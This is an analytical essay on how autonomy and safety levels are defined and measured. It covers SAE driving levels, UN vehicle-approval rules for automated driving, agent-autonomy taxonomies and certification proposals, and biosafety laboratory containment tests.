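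Under J3016, Tesla could cite the role of the human, who had to watch the road at all times, while its critics could cite the rule about test vehicles. The correct level depends on whether "the feature" is the version customers have today or the one the company hopes to sell later, and on whether an owner's manual or a chief executive's forecast is better evidence of intent. For the current version, the manual seems to be better evidence, which favors Level 2. But a regulator can't infer from this classification how often drivers have to step in, or what happens when they fail to.

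Autopilot, Tesla's older motorway feature, is an easier case. Wendling called it a Level 2 driver support feature. It checked that the driver's hands were on the steering wheel by sensing force on the wheel. Some users defeated the check by hanging a weight on the wheel, and some left the driver's seat while the car was moving. Under J3016, the feature was still Level 2 during those trips, even though nobody was watching the road.

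### Criticism and SAE's reply

In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) collect a decade of complaints about J3016, including that people read the numbers as a ranking regardless of what SAE says, and that one number has to describe both what the machine can do and what the human must do. Kim and colleagues suggest describing the two separately and replacing the numerals with names such as "assisted driving" and "supervised automation".

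They also report a survey taken before any Level 3 car was on sale in Europe, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. This misunderstanding is serious, but it is weak evidence against J3016 because product names are at least as likely to have caused it. In another study, four out of ten vehicles had the word "pilot" in the name of a Level 2 function.

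Drivers may also never see a feature's SAE level. SAE expects makers to explain its limits to users, for instance in the owner's manual. But Kim and colleagues looked at the manuals for several Level 2 systems, including Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and Cadillac's Super Cruise, and found the makers' own product names and no SAE levels.

Even specialists apply the scale differently. Kim and colleagues class lane keeping assistance as Level 1 because they use the term for a feature that continuously keeps the car centered. SAE uses the term for brief corrections, so it leaves lane keeping assistance off the scale.

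The new evidence in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* is limited because it comes mainly from a three-hour workshop with seven experts. But one plausible finding is that policymakers use the levels to explain automation to the public and switch to specific features and requirements when they write rules.

SAE replies that J3016 is a vocabulary. Wendling called it "a convention" that "could be other than it is", and said that without it people couldn't have these arguments. She also said the document was for engineers and "not really aimed at the general public". *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a ten-year retrospective from SAE, similarly credits the document with giving the field common terminology.

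Wendling rejected "Level 2+", a label that some suppliers use for hands-free systems. "There are no in-betweens," she said, because the human either has to watch the road or doesn't. She expected legal liability and complaints from competitors to deter companies from promising Level 3 and delivering Level 2. Those pressures may discourage inflated labels, but they give a company little reason to avoid a label that is too low, and the Tesla dispute was about whether the label was too low.

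The reply is a fair defense of J3016, which SAE never offered as a safety test. But problems arise when a legislature makes "Level 3 and above" the condition for a permit, because the rules that apply then depend on how the maker describes its own intentions. UN vehicle regulations and other approval rules have to supply the tests and limits that J3016 leaves out.

The criteria above come from the 2021 edition of SAE's taxonomy, which SAE wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). SAE now has a 2026 edition, and ISO lists its own version as due for revision. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025) covers vehicles over 10,000 pounds. China published a new recommended standard for driving automation levels in June 2026, according to Sina's *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?* (2026).

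### Ten levels, three axes and a rejection

In a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) listed ten ways to divide a decision between a human and a computer. In the best-known version of the list, the human does everything at Level 1. The computer offers options at Level 2, narrows them down at Level 3 and recommends one at Level 4. At Level 5 it acts if the human approves, and at Level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a set time. From Level 7 up it acts without waiting for the human. It always tells the human afterward at Level 7, does so on request at Level 8, and does so only when its program calls for it at Level 9. At Level 10 the human has no part in the decision.

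These levels are easier to check than SAE's. An inspector can see whether a veto button exists and time how long it stays active. But each level describes only one of the many decisions in a mission. A delivery drone might avoid birds at Level 7, choose its route at Level 6 and release its parcel at Level 5. One rater might grade the drone by its most autonomous function, and another by the function that could do the most damage. Kim and colleagues report that several researchers have considered adapting Sheridan's levels for cars, partly to cover driving shared by human and machine. They also cite a 2025 study that found problems with interpreting and applying these levels too.

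NIST came closer to real measurement with ALFUS, short for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, quote its definition of a fully autonomous system as one that can accomplish its mission, "within a defined scope, without human intervention". Below that point, ALFUS grades a system on three axes:

- Mission complexity covers matters such as the number of subtasks and how much coordination they need.
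- Environmental difficulty covers terrain, obstacles and weather.
- Human independence covers how often and for how long an operator has to be involved.

Each axis includes things a tester can count, but combining the three axes into one level is difficult. Suppose testers score two drones from 0 to 10 on each axis. The first maps flat farmland with almost no help, and scores 2 for mission, 2 for environment and 9 for independence. The second searches a collapsed building while its operator steps in every few minutes, and scores 7, 8 and 3. The averages are 4.3 and 6, so the second drone seems more autonomous. If independence counts double, the averages become 5.5 and 5.25, and the first drone scores higher.

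Neither weighting is wrong, because no fact about drones determines how many obstacles per hectare are worth one fewer intervention per hour. The axes also affect each other, since the farmland drone would need far more help in the rubble. Reporting interventions per hour for a stated mission and environment would be more informative. That quantity has a unit, and two testers could compare their results if they also agreed on when an operator should step in. Otherwise, a nervous operator would make the same drone look less independent than a relaxed one would.

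The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, rejected autonomy levels altogether in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It concluded that the many studies of levels had done little to help designers. Levels drew attention to the computer, when success depended on how the computer and its operator worked together. They also implied that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, although the division of work can change from minute to minute. The board recommended that designers decide explicitly which functions to give the human and which to give the machine, at each stage of the mission and for each person involved. This is sensible advice for someone building a drone, but a regulator who followed it would have to replace one number with a long table, and someone would still have to decide which entries are acceptable.

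### User roles and certificates for AI agents

AI agents are programs that use AI models to carry out tasks, for instance by browsing the web or running code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades them by the role left to the user, who may be a person or another agent.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help on request |
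| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback when the agent asks |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and resolves blockages |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can only switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues state that an agent's autonomy level is a design decision, separate from its ability. They illustrate all five levels with the same model, tools and request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI, and change only how the user is involved. An agent that can use only a calculator is still highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision.

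They propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator, issue "autonomy certificates". Each would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent goes no higher than the stated level, and the outside body would then run private tests. Adding a tool, or moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again.

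The proposal goes beyond J3016 because someone other than the maker checks the claim. It could also include a quantity to measure. A Level 4 agent is supposed to get approval before consequential actions, so a tester could count how often it skips that step. By the 3/p rule for failure-free tests, about 3,000 occasions without a lapse would show with 95% confidence that the agent skips approval less than once in 1,000 occasions. But the testers would first have to agree on which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues list as an open question.

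The levels are also close enough together that careful raters can disagree about which one applies. In the paper's example, an agent that proposes a bullet-pointed report and waits for approval is at Level 4, while one that asks what the user wants from the report is at Level 3. An agent could easily do both in one session.

To determine an agent's level, Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as Level 5 if its success rate reaches a threshold T. If it falls short, a user helps, first only by approving or rejecting actions, then by giving advice, and so on until the agent reaches T. The agent's level is set by the least help it needs to reach T.

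This procedure fits poorly with the paper's own definition of the levels. Suppose an agent completes 70% of the tasks alone and 92% with a user approving its actions. It is at Level 5 if T is 60% and at Level 4 if T is 90%, even though its design is the same. The test measures how much help the agent needs, which depends mostly on its ability, as a time horizon does. A weak agent that cannot consult anyone is Level 5 by definition, but it fails the first round, and no user can help it pass a later one. Two raters could get the same answer only if they agreed on the tasks, on T and on how helpful the user should be.

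### Reading the level from the code

Cihon and colleagues assess an agent's autonomy by reading its source code instead of running it. This is cheaper and safer than a live test, though it misses behavior that appears only in use. The method suits autonomy because autonomy is mostly a design decision, and many such decisions appear in the code. In AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, one setting determines whether an agent consults a human always, never, or only about when to stop.

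Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, rating each as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. They then measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

Here P is the proportion of rater pairs that agree, and P<sub>e</sub> is the proportion that would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

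| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | No set end | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
| Environment | Restricted internet and computing | Open internet and the host computer | 0.60 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |
| Actions | Conversation only | Runs any code | 0.30 |

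The overall kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues describe as substantial agreement. Actions were hard to rate because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other software. Observability was hard to rate because users may not understand logs that help developers.

The low kappa for actions overstates how much the raters disagreed. In the final scores, eight of the ten applications were in the higher category for actions and two in the middle. If the individual raters' scores had the same spread, two raters would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8<sup>2</sup> + 0.2<sup>2</sup>), and a kappa of 0.30 would mean they actually agreed about 78% of the time. The same calculation gives about 80% for orchestration, where the scores varied more, so two raters would disagree on roughly one application in five for either attribute.

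That may be good enough for a survey of open-source software, but it is a poor basis for a certificate. Multiplying the results of the same calculation for all five attributes suggests that two raters would give identical profiles to only about 30% of applications. The true figure may be higher, because disagreements probably cluster in the confusing applications. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only ten applications.

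A single score would bring back the problem with the drones. The application GPT-Academic can run any code on the host computer but always consults the user, while another, AutoTx, has tighter limits but never consults anyone. If the categories count as 1, 2 and 3 points, GPT-Academic gets 12 points and AutoTx 11, but counting the human-in-the-loop score twice puts AutoTx ahead by 14 to 13.

### A compendium of criteria

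Raters may also disagree about whether a program is an agent at all. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026) notes that OpenAI's definition emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasizes models that direct their own processes and tool use. The survey treats being an agent as a matter of degree, with five dimensions, and collects existing metrics and benchmarks for them: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behavior, and coherence over time.

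Two testers should get nearly the same number on some of the metrics. To measure prompt robustness, for example, a tester runs a set of tasks, runs them again with the instructions reworded but their meaning unchanged, and divides the second success rate by the first. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The result is reproducible if the testers share the tasks and rewordings, but it measures reliability, so an agent at any of Feng and colleagues' five levels could get the same score.

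Other metrics leave more to the tester. One index of skill with tools awards a point for "optimal use" and deducts half a point for ignoring a better tool, so somebody has to decide which tool was best. A "granularity score" judges whether an agent has split a task into a sensible number of steps, by comparing its plan with a reference plan:

GS = 1 − |agent steps − reference steps| / max(agent steps, reference steps)

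The proposed pass mark is 0.75. An agent that uses seven steps passes with a score of 0.875 if the reference plan has eight steps, but fails with 0.70 if the plan has ten. Two testers who wrote their own reference plans could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same agent, even if both calculated the score correctly.

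## How vehicle approval rules put numbers on automated driving

SAE's J3016 doesn't specify how many seconds the driver of a Level 3 car has to take over, and it sets no pass/fail requirements for cars. Regulators who approve cars for sale needed numbers, and they got them by regulating something much narrower than a level. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers only automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes for long periods without driver input. It applies only to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes of traffic.

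On a road like that, most emergencies involve the car ahead braking, another car cutting in, or something stationary in the lane. A committee can list those events and set a limit for each. It could hardly do the same for all of Level 3, which might include city streets in the rain.

To get approval, the manufacturer submits a vehicle and its documentation to a national authority, which has the vehicle tested and audits the documentation. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it.

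### From 60 to 130 km/h

The earlier text of *UN Regulation No. 157* (2022) limited the function to passenger cars and to 60 km/h, which on a motorway mostly means traffic jams. An amendment in 2022 added vans, trucks and buses, and another, in force since January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the vehicle must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place if the driver doesn't respond, because stopping in lane, though tolerable in a jam, is very dangerous in fast traffic.

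The maker also has to declare how far ahead the sensors can reliably detect objects, and testers check the figure on a track. The declared range must be at least 46 meters for a top speed of 60 km/h and 150 meters for 130 km/h. These minimums assume braking at 5 m/s². At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), stopping at that rate takes 36.1² ÷ (2 × 5), or 130 meters. That leaves 20 meters, or a little over half a second, for the car to recognize the obstacle and start braking.

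The UN regulation defines the minimum following distance as the vehicle's speed multiplied by a minimum time gap. At 60 km/h, the gap is 1.6 seconds (26.7 meters) for a car and 2.4 seconds (40 meters) for a truck or bus. When the regulators raised the speed limit, they set no UN figure for speeds above 60 km/h, where the vehicle must keep whatever distance national traffic law requires.

### Ten seconds to take over

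When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand", with a visual signal plus a sound or vibration. It must escalate the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins to stop, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began unless there is a severe failure. It should brake at no more than 4 m/s² and turn on its hazard lights.

For an event known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event. At a steady 130 km/h, the car covers 361 meters in 10 seconds and needs another 163 meters to stop, so the demand has to come at least 524 meters before the exit.

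The car also has to monitor whether the driver is able to take over. It checks for signs such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, and at least two separate signs must have confirmed within the past 30 seconds that the driver is available. Otherwise it gives a warning, and after at most 15 more seconds it issues a transition demand. With the 10 seconds allowed for responding to that demand, a driver who falls asleep could travel for 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometers at 130 km/h, before the car begins to stop. The system is still driving during that time.

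These rules replace "will respond appropriately" with criteria an inspector can check. When a driver takes hold of the wheel after a takeover demand, the car hands over control only once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for instance by detecting that they are looking mainly at the road. (A driver can also override the car by steering, or by using the pedals while holding the wheel.) Gaze is still a proxy for attention, because someone who has just looked up from a film may be facing the road without yet understanding why the car issued the demand.

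### Which collisions the car must avoid

The cut-in rule is the regulation's most precise attempt to separate a culpable crash from an unavoidable one. It uses time to collision (TTC), which is the gap to the other vehicle divided by the closing speed. The automated car must avoid a collision whenever

TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the closing speed in meters per second, 6 is the assumed braking in m/s², and 0.35 is an allowance in seconds. The testers take the TTC at the moment when the outside of the intruding car's front tire is 30 centimeters past the lane marking.

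Suppose the automated car is doing 110 km/h and a car doing 80 km/h moves in front of it. The closing speed is 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s, so the limit is 8.33/12 + 0.35, or 1.04 seconds. Multiplying by the closing speed gives a gap of 8.7 meters. This rule requires the automated car to avoid a collision only if the gap is larger than that.

The formula follows from the physics of braking. Braking at 6 m/s² to eliminate a closing speed of v m/s takes v²/12 meters of the gap, which is 5.8 meters here. The car closes another 2.9 meters during the 0.35 seconds.

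The rule applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The formula is the same in the 2022 and 2023 documents. *UN R157* (2025), a page on the vehicle-rule tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, summarizes a later supplement. The supplement deals with lane changes and engine restarts and doesn't appear to affect the formula.

The UN text doesn't explain the 0.35 seconds, but the European Union's 2022 rule for driverless vehicles has a similar formula and names each part. It allows 0.1 seconds to start braking and 0.3 seconds to reach full braking. Its table of results implies that half of the 0.3 seconds counts as lost time, for a total allowance of 0.25 seconds. In the example above, an EU driverless car would therefore have to cope with a gap of 7.9 meters. For a shuttle with standing passengers, the EU assumes braking of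 only 2.4 m/s² in a cut-in, and the gap grows to 15.8 meters. The EU amended the annex containing this rule in 2026, so the current figures may differ.

### The "competent and careful" driver as a set of numbers

No list of formulas covers every motorway situation. For the rest, Regulation 157 requires the car to minimize risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. An annex offers two simulated drivers as guidance. If a simulated driver avoids a crash, that crash counts as preventable, and the automated car should avoid it too.

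| | Braking-only driver (model 1) | Anticipating driver (model 2) |
|---|---|---|
| When the driver sees a risk | The other car strays over 0.375 m from its lane center, with a collision less than 2 seconds away | A risk score based on speeds and distance rises above zero |
| Time to evaluate the risk | 0.4 seconds | None listed |
| Delay before braking starts | 0.75 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Maximum braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | 6 m/s² |
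| Build-up of braking | 0.6 seconds to the maximum | 12.65 m/s² per second |

The braking-only driver does nothing for 1.15 seconds after the other car strays, then brakes hard. The anticipating driver checks whether the other car will reach the lane before the automated car has passed it. If so, the driver brakes in proportion to the risk, at up to 4 m/s² when the risk is moderate and up to 6 m/s² when it is critical.

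Both drivers count as competent and careful, but they behave very differently. With the cars at 110 and 80 km/h again, the braking-only driver sees no danger until the gap is under 17 meters, while under the anticipating driver's formula, gentle braking begins at about 108 meters.

The annex cites no study for these values and says only that the braking-only figures take account of how attentive drivers behave with driver assistance. Some of the anticipating driver's values seem to come from the braking-only model, since the delay is the same and reaching 0.774 g over 0.6 seconds works out at 12.65 m/s² per second. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre hosts the software for the anticipating driver in a public online repository. Anyone can use it to reproduce a verdict, but checking whether real careful drivers react in 0.75 seconds would take data that the regulation doesn't supply.

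The simulated drivers and the cut-in formula can also set different standards. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the braking-only driver needs about 2 seconds between the other car straying and the impact to avoid a crash. The formula's threshold is 1.04 seconds, measured from the later point when the other car is already across the line. The two standards match if the other car takes about 0.94 seconds to go from straying to crossing the line. If it moves faster, the formula requires the automated system to avoid some crashes that the simulated driver couldn't. If it moves more slowly, the simulated driver can avoid some crashes that the formula doesn't require the system to avoid, and an inspector would have to rely on the regulation's general ban on "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions.

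The regulation assumes that drivers around the automated car react more slowly than the benchmark driver. Before an ordinary lane change, the car must allow a driver approaching from behind up to 1.4 seconds to react, and must not make that driver brake harder than 3 m/s². Assuming a quick benchmark driver and slow surrounding drivers is sensibly cautious, because both assumptions make the test harder for the car.

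### Where the numbers ran out

Even Regulation 157 has an important requirement without a number. The system must be free of "unreasonable risk", meaning the overall risk may not be higher than in a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. To decide whether the maker has met this requirement, an authority reads the maker's safety documents, audits its processes and makes spot checks.

Once regulators turned to cars that drive themselves in cities, this kind of judgement became the main part of approval. UN working groups wrote a general regulation on automated driving systems, now numbered 185. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the work said the regulation relies more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

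A safety case is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes its parts as claims, arguments and evidence. A maker might claim that its car handles roadworks safely, argue that the car recognizes cones and signs in time, and offer simulations, track tests and road logs as evidence. Regulators audit whether the maker's chosen scenarios cover what the car could reasonably be expected to meet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that makers must show that their simulators are credible, run an audited safety management system throughout the product's life, fit a data recorder, and report on how the cars perform after sale.

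The standard is still the competent and careful human driver, but makers now help define that driver. Draft guidance summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for each maker to explain how it determines and applies the concept, and treats no approach as better than another. A maker could compare its car with a reference driver, like the ones in Regulation 157, or judge the car's behavior directly. The gap between 17 and 108 meters suggests that this choice could make a large difference.

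A footnote in the EU's 2022 rule suggests 10<sup>-7</sup> deaths per hour of operation as an "indicative" criterion of overall safety for putting driverless vehicles on the market. Makers may use other metrics if they can justify them. By the 3/p rule, showing that a vehicle meets this criterion by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 cars driving nonstop. Makers therefore have to support the number with arguments and simulations, so the authority still has to judge a safety case.

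### Not yet in force

The UN's vehicle forum voted for Regulation 185 in June 2026, but the regulation cannot take effect before late January 2027, much later than the month or so that UN News expected. A treaty notice dated July 30 (United Nations, 2026) gives the countries that are party to the underlying 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period if no more than a fifth of them object.

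The forum also adopted a parallel text, as a template for national rules, under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each country is expected to begin adopting some or all of the template at home or explain in writing why it can't.

Regulation 157 will remain, though a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under the new regulation. If adopted, it would let a manufacturer choose between meeting the 1.04-second requirement and defending a safety case. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organizations, welcomed the new rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

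### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same wording as the UN. It requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and at making the roads safer overall. The phrase echoes British law on careless driving, where courts compare a driver's conduct with what they would expect of a competent and careful driver. Courts make that comparison after the event, on the facts of one case, but an approval authority has to make it in advance for millions of journeys, and the Act doesn't specify a reaction time or braking rate to use.

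British officials have favored flexibility at the UN too. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) lists a British proposal from May 2026 that would have manufacturers explain how they interpret the human-driver standard and would allow for national differences.

China began by permitting particular functions on particular roads. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 cars, one for traffic jams at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing and the other for speeds up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. This resembles the original Regulation 157 but narrows the domain further, to named roads.

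China's 2026 mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 is much broader. China's delegate told the UN working group in January that the national rule builds on the draft global text, with "additional and more detailed provisions". The Chinese approach therefore looks more prescriptive than the British one, although both start from a safety case or something close to it. More detailed rules make it easier for two inspectors to agree, but someone has to justify each additional number.

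### The freeway closure

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that month that several of the cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets.

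Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and that figure would be the same if its cars had stopped at the cones. Crash rates count harm that has already happened, while a closure exists to protect people working on foot where drivers don't expect them. A fleet can have an excellent average and still handle one uncommon situation badly. Cars running the same software are also likely to repeat the same mistake, as several of these did.

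Regulation 157 lists road construction and approaching enforcement vehicles among the unplanned events that require a transition demand. A robotaxi can't use this approach because it has no driver to receive the demand.

A more useful measure would be the share of closures that a car handles correctly. If Waymo's cars met 300 closures in a row without entering one, that would show with 95% confidence that they get fewer than 1 in 100 wrong. That much testing is manageable, but somebody has to think of closures beforehand. Monitoring in service can help with situations nobody thought of, provided that makers have to report more than crashes. The draft guidance summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) includes thresholds for reporting "critical occurrences", and where regulators set them will determine whether makers have to report an incident like this one.

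### Designing to the test

Because the formula is public, engineers know exactly what to optimize. A maker could tune its car to handle a gap of 8.7 meters at a closing speed of 30 km/h and put little effort into anything the rule doesn't cover.

Tuning a car to the formula is mostly harmless in the situation the rule describes, because the car does avoid those cut-in collisions. But the formula assumes that the intruding car holds its speed, and drivers often cut in and then brake because traffic ahead is slowing. If the intruding car brakes at 3 m/s² as it crosses the line, the automated car needs a gap of about 18 meters instead of 8.7. A maker that designed only to the formula could therefore sell a car that crashes in this case. The regulation's general duties and audits are supposed to catch the problem, but they depend on an inspector asking about it.

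Fixed scenarios have the advantage of holding every maker to the same standard and letting a small company find out what it has to achieve. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of automated driving safety, makes a similar argument in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcoming uniform requirements because fragmented ones caused confusion and extra work for developers. But this argument fits Regulation 157 better than Regulation 185, the text he was praising. If each maker can choose its own interpretation of the careful driver, makers share a procedure, but the standard may vary with how persuasive the maker is and how skeptical the authority is.

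Despite this objection, fixed scenarios are worth keeping, as long as they are not the only test. The EU's 2022 rule requires makers to use its listed scenarios wherever they are relevant to the car's domain, document any departure from the listed values, and generate further scenarios for other critical situations they could reasonably foresee. Makers would gain much less from designing to the test if an authority also kept some of its own test scenarios private and changed them between approvals.

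## Biosafety levels and what a laboratory inspection measures

Unlike an SAE level, a biosafety level comes with a list of physical features that an inspector can look for. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish the usual US list in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), a manual whose sixth edition dates from 2020. The table draws on *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) by ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals.

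| Level | Organisms | Main containment features |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well understood, not known to consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Gloves, handwashing, clean work surfaces |
| BSL-2 | Cause human disease, moderate risk | Limited access, ventilated cabinet for work that may splash or create an aerosol |
| BSL-3 | May cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | Cabinet for all live material, two self-closing doors in a row, ducted ventilation that draws air inward |
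| BSL-4 | Often fatal, spread through the air, no vaccine or treatment | Sealed shell, airlocks, air-supplied suits, separate ventilation |

Each biosafety level includes the recommendations of the levels below it, but none sets a maximum failure rate. A SIL 3 valve must fail less than once per 1,000 demands, whereas BSL-3 sets no limit on a laboratory's infections or escapes per year.

### Risk groups and the choice of level

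Biosafety levels describe the room, the equipment and the working practices. Organisms have a separate scale of risk groups, also numbered 1 to 4. Risk Group 1 contains organisms that don't make healthy adults ill, and Risk Group 4 contains those that cause serious or fatal disease, usually with no treatment. The two numbers often match, so the scales are easy to confuse.

The World Health Organization's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A risk group mostly reflects severity. The probability depends on what people do with the organism. A sealed tube in a freezer is much less likely to infect anyone than the same tube in a centrifuge.

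The same bacterium can therefore require two different levels, depending on the work. *Burkholderia pseudomallei* causes melioidosis, a serious tropical infection. According to ABSA International, the sixth edition of BMBL moved most handling of contaminated samples to BSL-3, but it recommends BSL-2 for starting cultures from patients' samples that might contain the bacterium. For some strains of another species, BSL-2 rooms with BSL-3 practices may be enough. Biosafety evidently allows such arrangements between levels, whereas SAE's committee chair said there are no in-betweens for driving levels.

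The laboratory's own institution usually chooses the biosafety level, through a six-step risk assessment involving its biosafety staff, managers and researchers. Two competent committees could choose different levels for the same experiment. An inspector who confirms that a room meets BSL-3 hasn't established that BSL-3 was the right choice.

### Commissioning a Level 3 room

Suppose a university builds a BSL-3 room, 6.7 meters long, 3.3 wide and 3 high, for tuberculosis research. Engineers have to show that the containment works before anyone brings in live bacteria.

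The innermost barrier is the biological safety cabinet, a ventilated workbench with an opening for the worker's arms. It is also the part with the best measurements. CDC/NIH's *Appendix A—Primary Containment for Biohazards*, part of BMBL, describes filters that stop at least 99.99% of particles about 0.3 micrometers across. Filter efficiency at this size is an unusually good measurand because these particles get through most easily, so a filter that passes at this size also passes for larger and smaller particles.

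Air must also flow in through the opening at a minimum of 75 or 100 feet per minute (0.38 or 0.51 m/s), depending on the type of cabinet, to keep microbes away from the worker. The usual standard, NSF/ANSI 49, covers cabinet design and tests after installation. A certifier repeats those tests at least once a year and whenever someone moves the cabinet, since a move can break the filter's seals. NSF, the organization behind the standard, has accredited certifiers since 1993 through written and practical exams. CDC/NIH strongly recommend using an accredited certifier but don't require it.

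Even a cabinet's airflow reading depends on the measurement method. Certifiers put a hood over the cabinet's opening, while ventilation engineers take readings inside the duct, and the two can get different air volumes from the same cabinet. For certain ducted cabinets, NSF publishes values that let the two groups reconcile their readings. The test is also less demanding than real use, where a colleague walking past or a quick sweep of the arm can disrupt the air curtain, which moves at only about one mile per hour.

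The next barrier is inward airflow. Fans remove more air from the room than they supply, so air flows in from the corridor. Some agencies set numerical requirements for this. Ziegler and Tremblay (2019), in *Boundary Integrity Testing of CL3 (BSL3) Biological Containment Laboratories*, report that US Department of Agriculture design standards require a pressure difference of 0.05 inches of water (about 12 pascals), and that NIH standards require 47 liters of air per second to flow from the corridor into each laboratory.

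The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates US laboratories that hold especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, tests the direction of airflow directly. Its *Policy Statement* (2014) requires someone with relevant expertise to verify what happens when the exhaust fan fails, and when power is lost and restored. The room passes if no laboratory air gets outside the containment boundary, which includes the anteroom. If the pressure briefly turns slightly positive, staff may repeat the test with a smoke stick at the base of the closed door.

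A smoke test can therefore take precedence over a gauge reading. That seems right, because pressure is a proxy for where the air goes, and a gauge measures pressure only where it is installed. Tradeline (2014), a publisher on laboratory buildings, describes a facility with an obvious ventilation problem whose automated monitoring system reported that everything was fine, because nobody had set it up to read pressures in the right places.

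The program requires repeat failure tests only after major changes to the ventilation or major problems with it. By the formula for failure-free tests, one clean trial rules out only a failure probability above 95%, with 95% confidence. One trial is more useful than that suggests, because a wiring mistake would probably show up every time, but it would usually miss a damper that sticks once in fifty attempts.

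### How airtight is "sealed"?

The engineers also have to decide how much the room may leak, mainly because staff sometimes disinfect the whole room with a gas such as formaldehyde. They usually do this with the ventilation shut off, and the gas could then leak into neighboring rooms. Germs are a smaller concern because they should stay inside the cabinet and the fans pull air inward.

Ziegler and Tremblay, writing for the engineering firm Merrick, found only two sets of standards that gave a leakage figure for ordinary Level 3 laboratories, one from Australia and New Zealand and one from Germany. The fifth edition of BMBL said that surfaces "should be sealed". Canada and Britain relied on smoke tests, and British guidance warned that the sensitivity of these tests depends heavily on the tester's skill.

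The table applies the figures to the tuberculosis room at a test pressure of 250 pascals, about 20 times the working pressure difference given above. It also includes a US rule for containment greenhouses and Merrick's specification.

| Source | Limit as written | Allowed leak, liters per second |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand, recommended | 2 l/s at 200 Pa, for any room | 2.2 |
| Germany | 0.036 l/s per m² of surface at 250 Pa | 3.8 |
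| US agricultural greenhouses | 0.152 l/s per m² of surface at 300 Pa | 14.5 |
| Merrick | 2% of room volume per minute at 500 Pa | 15.6 |
| Australia and New Zealand, upper limit | 20 l/s at 200 Pa, for any room | 22.4 |

The strictest and loosest figures come from the same standard, and the loosest is ten times higher. The standard allows the higher figure for some rooms where all work is done in cabinets, provided precautions are taken during fumigation.

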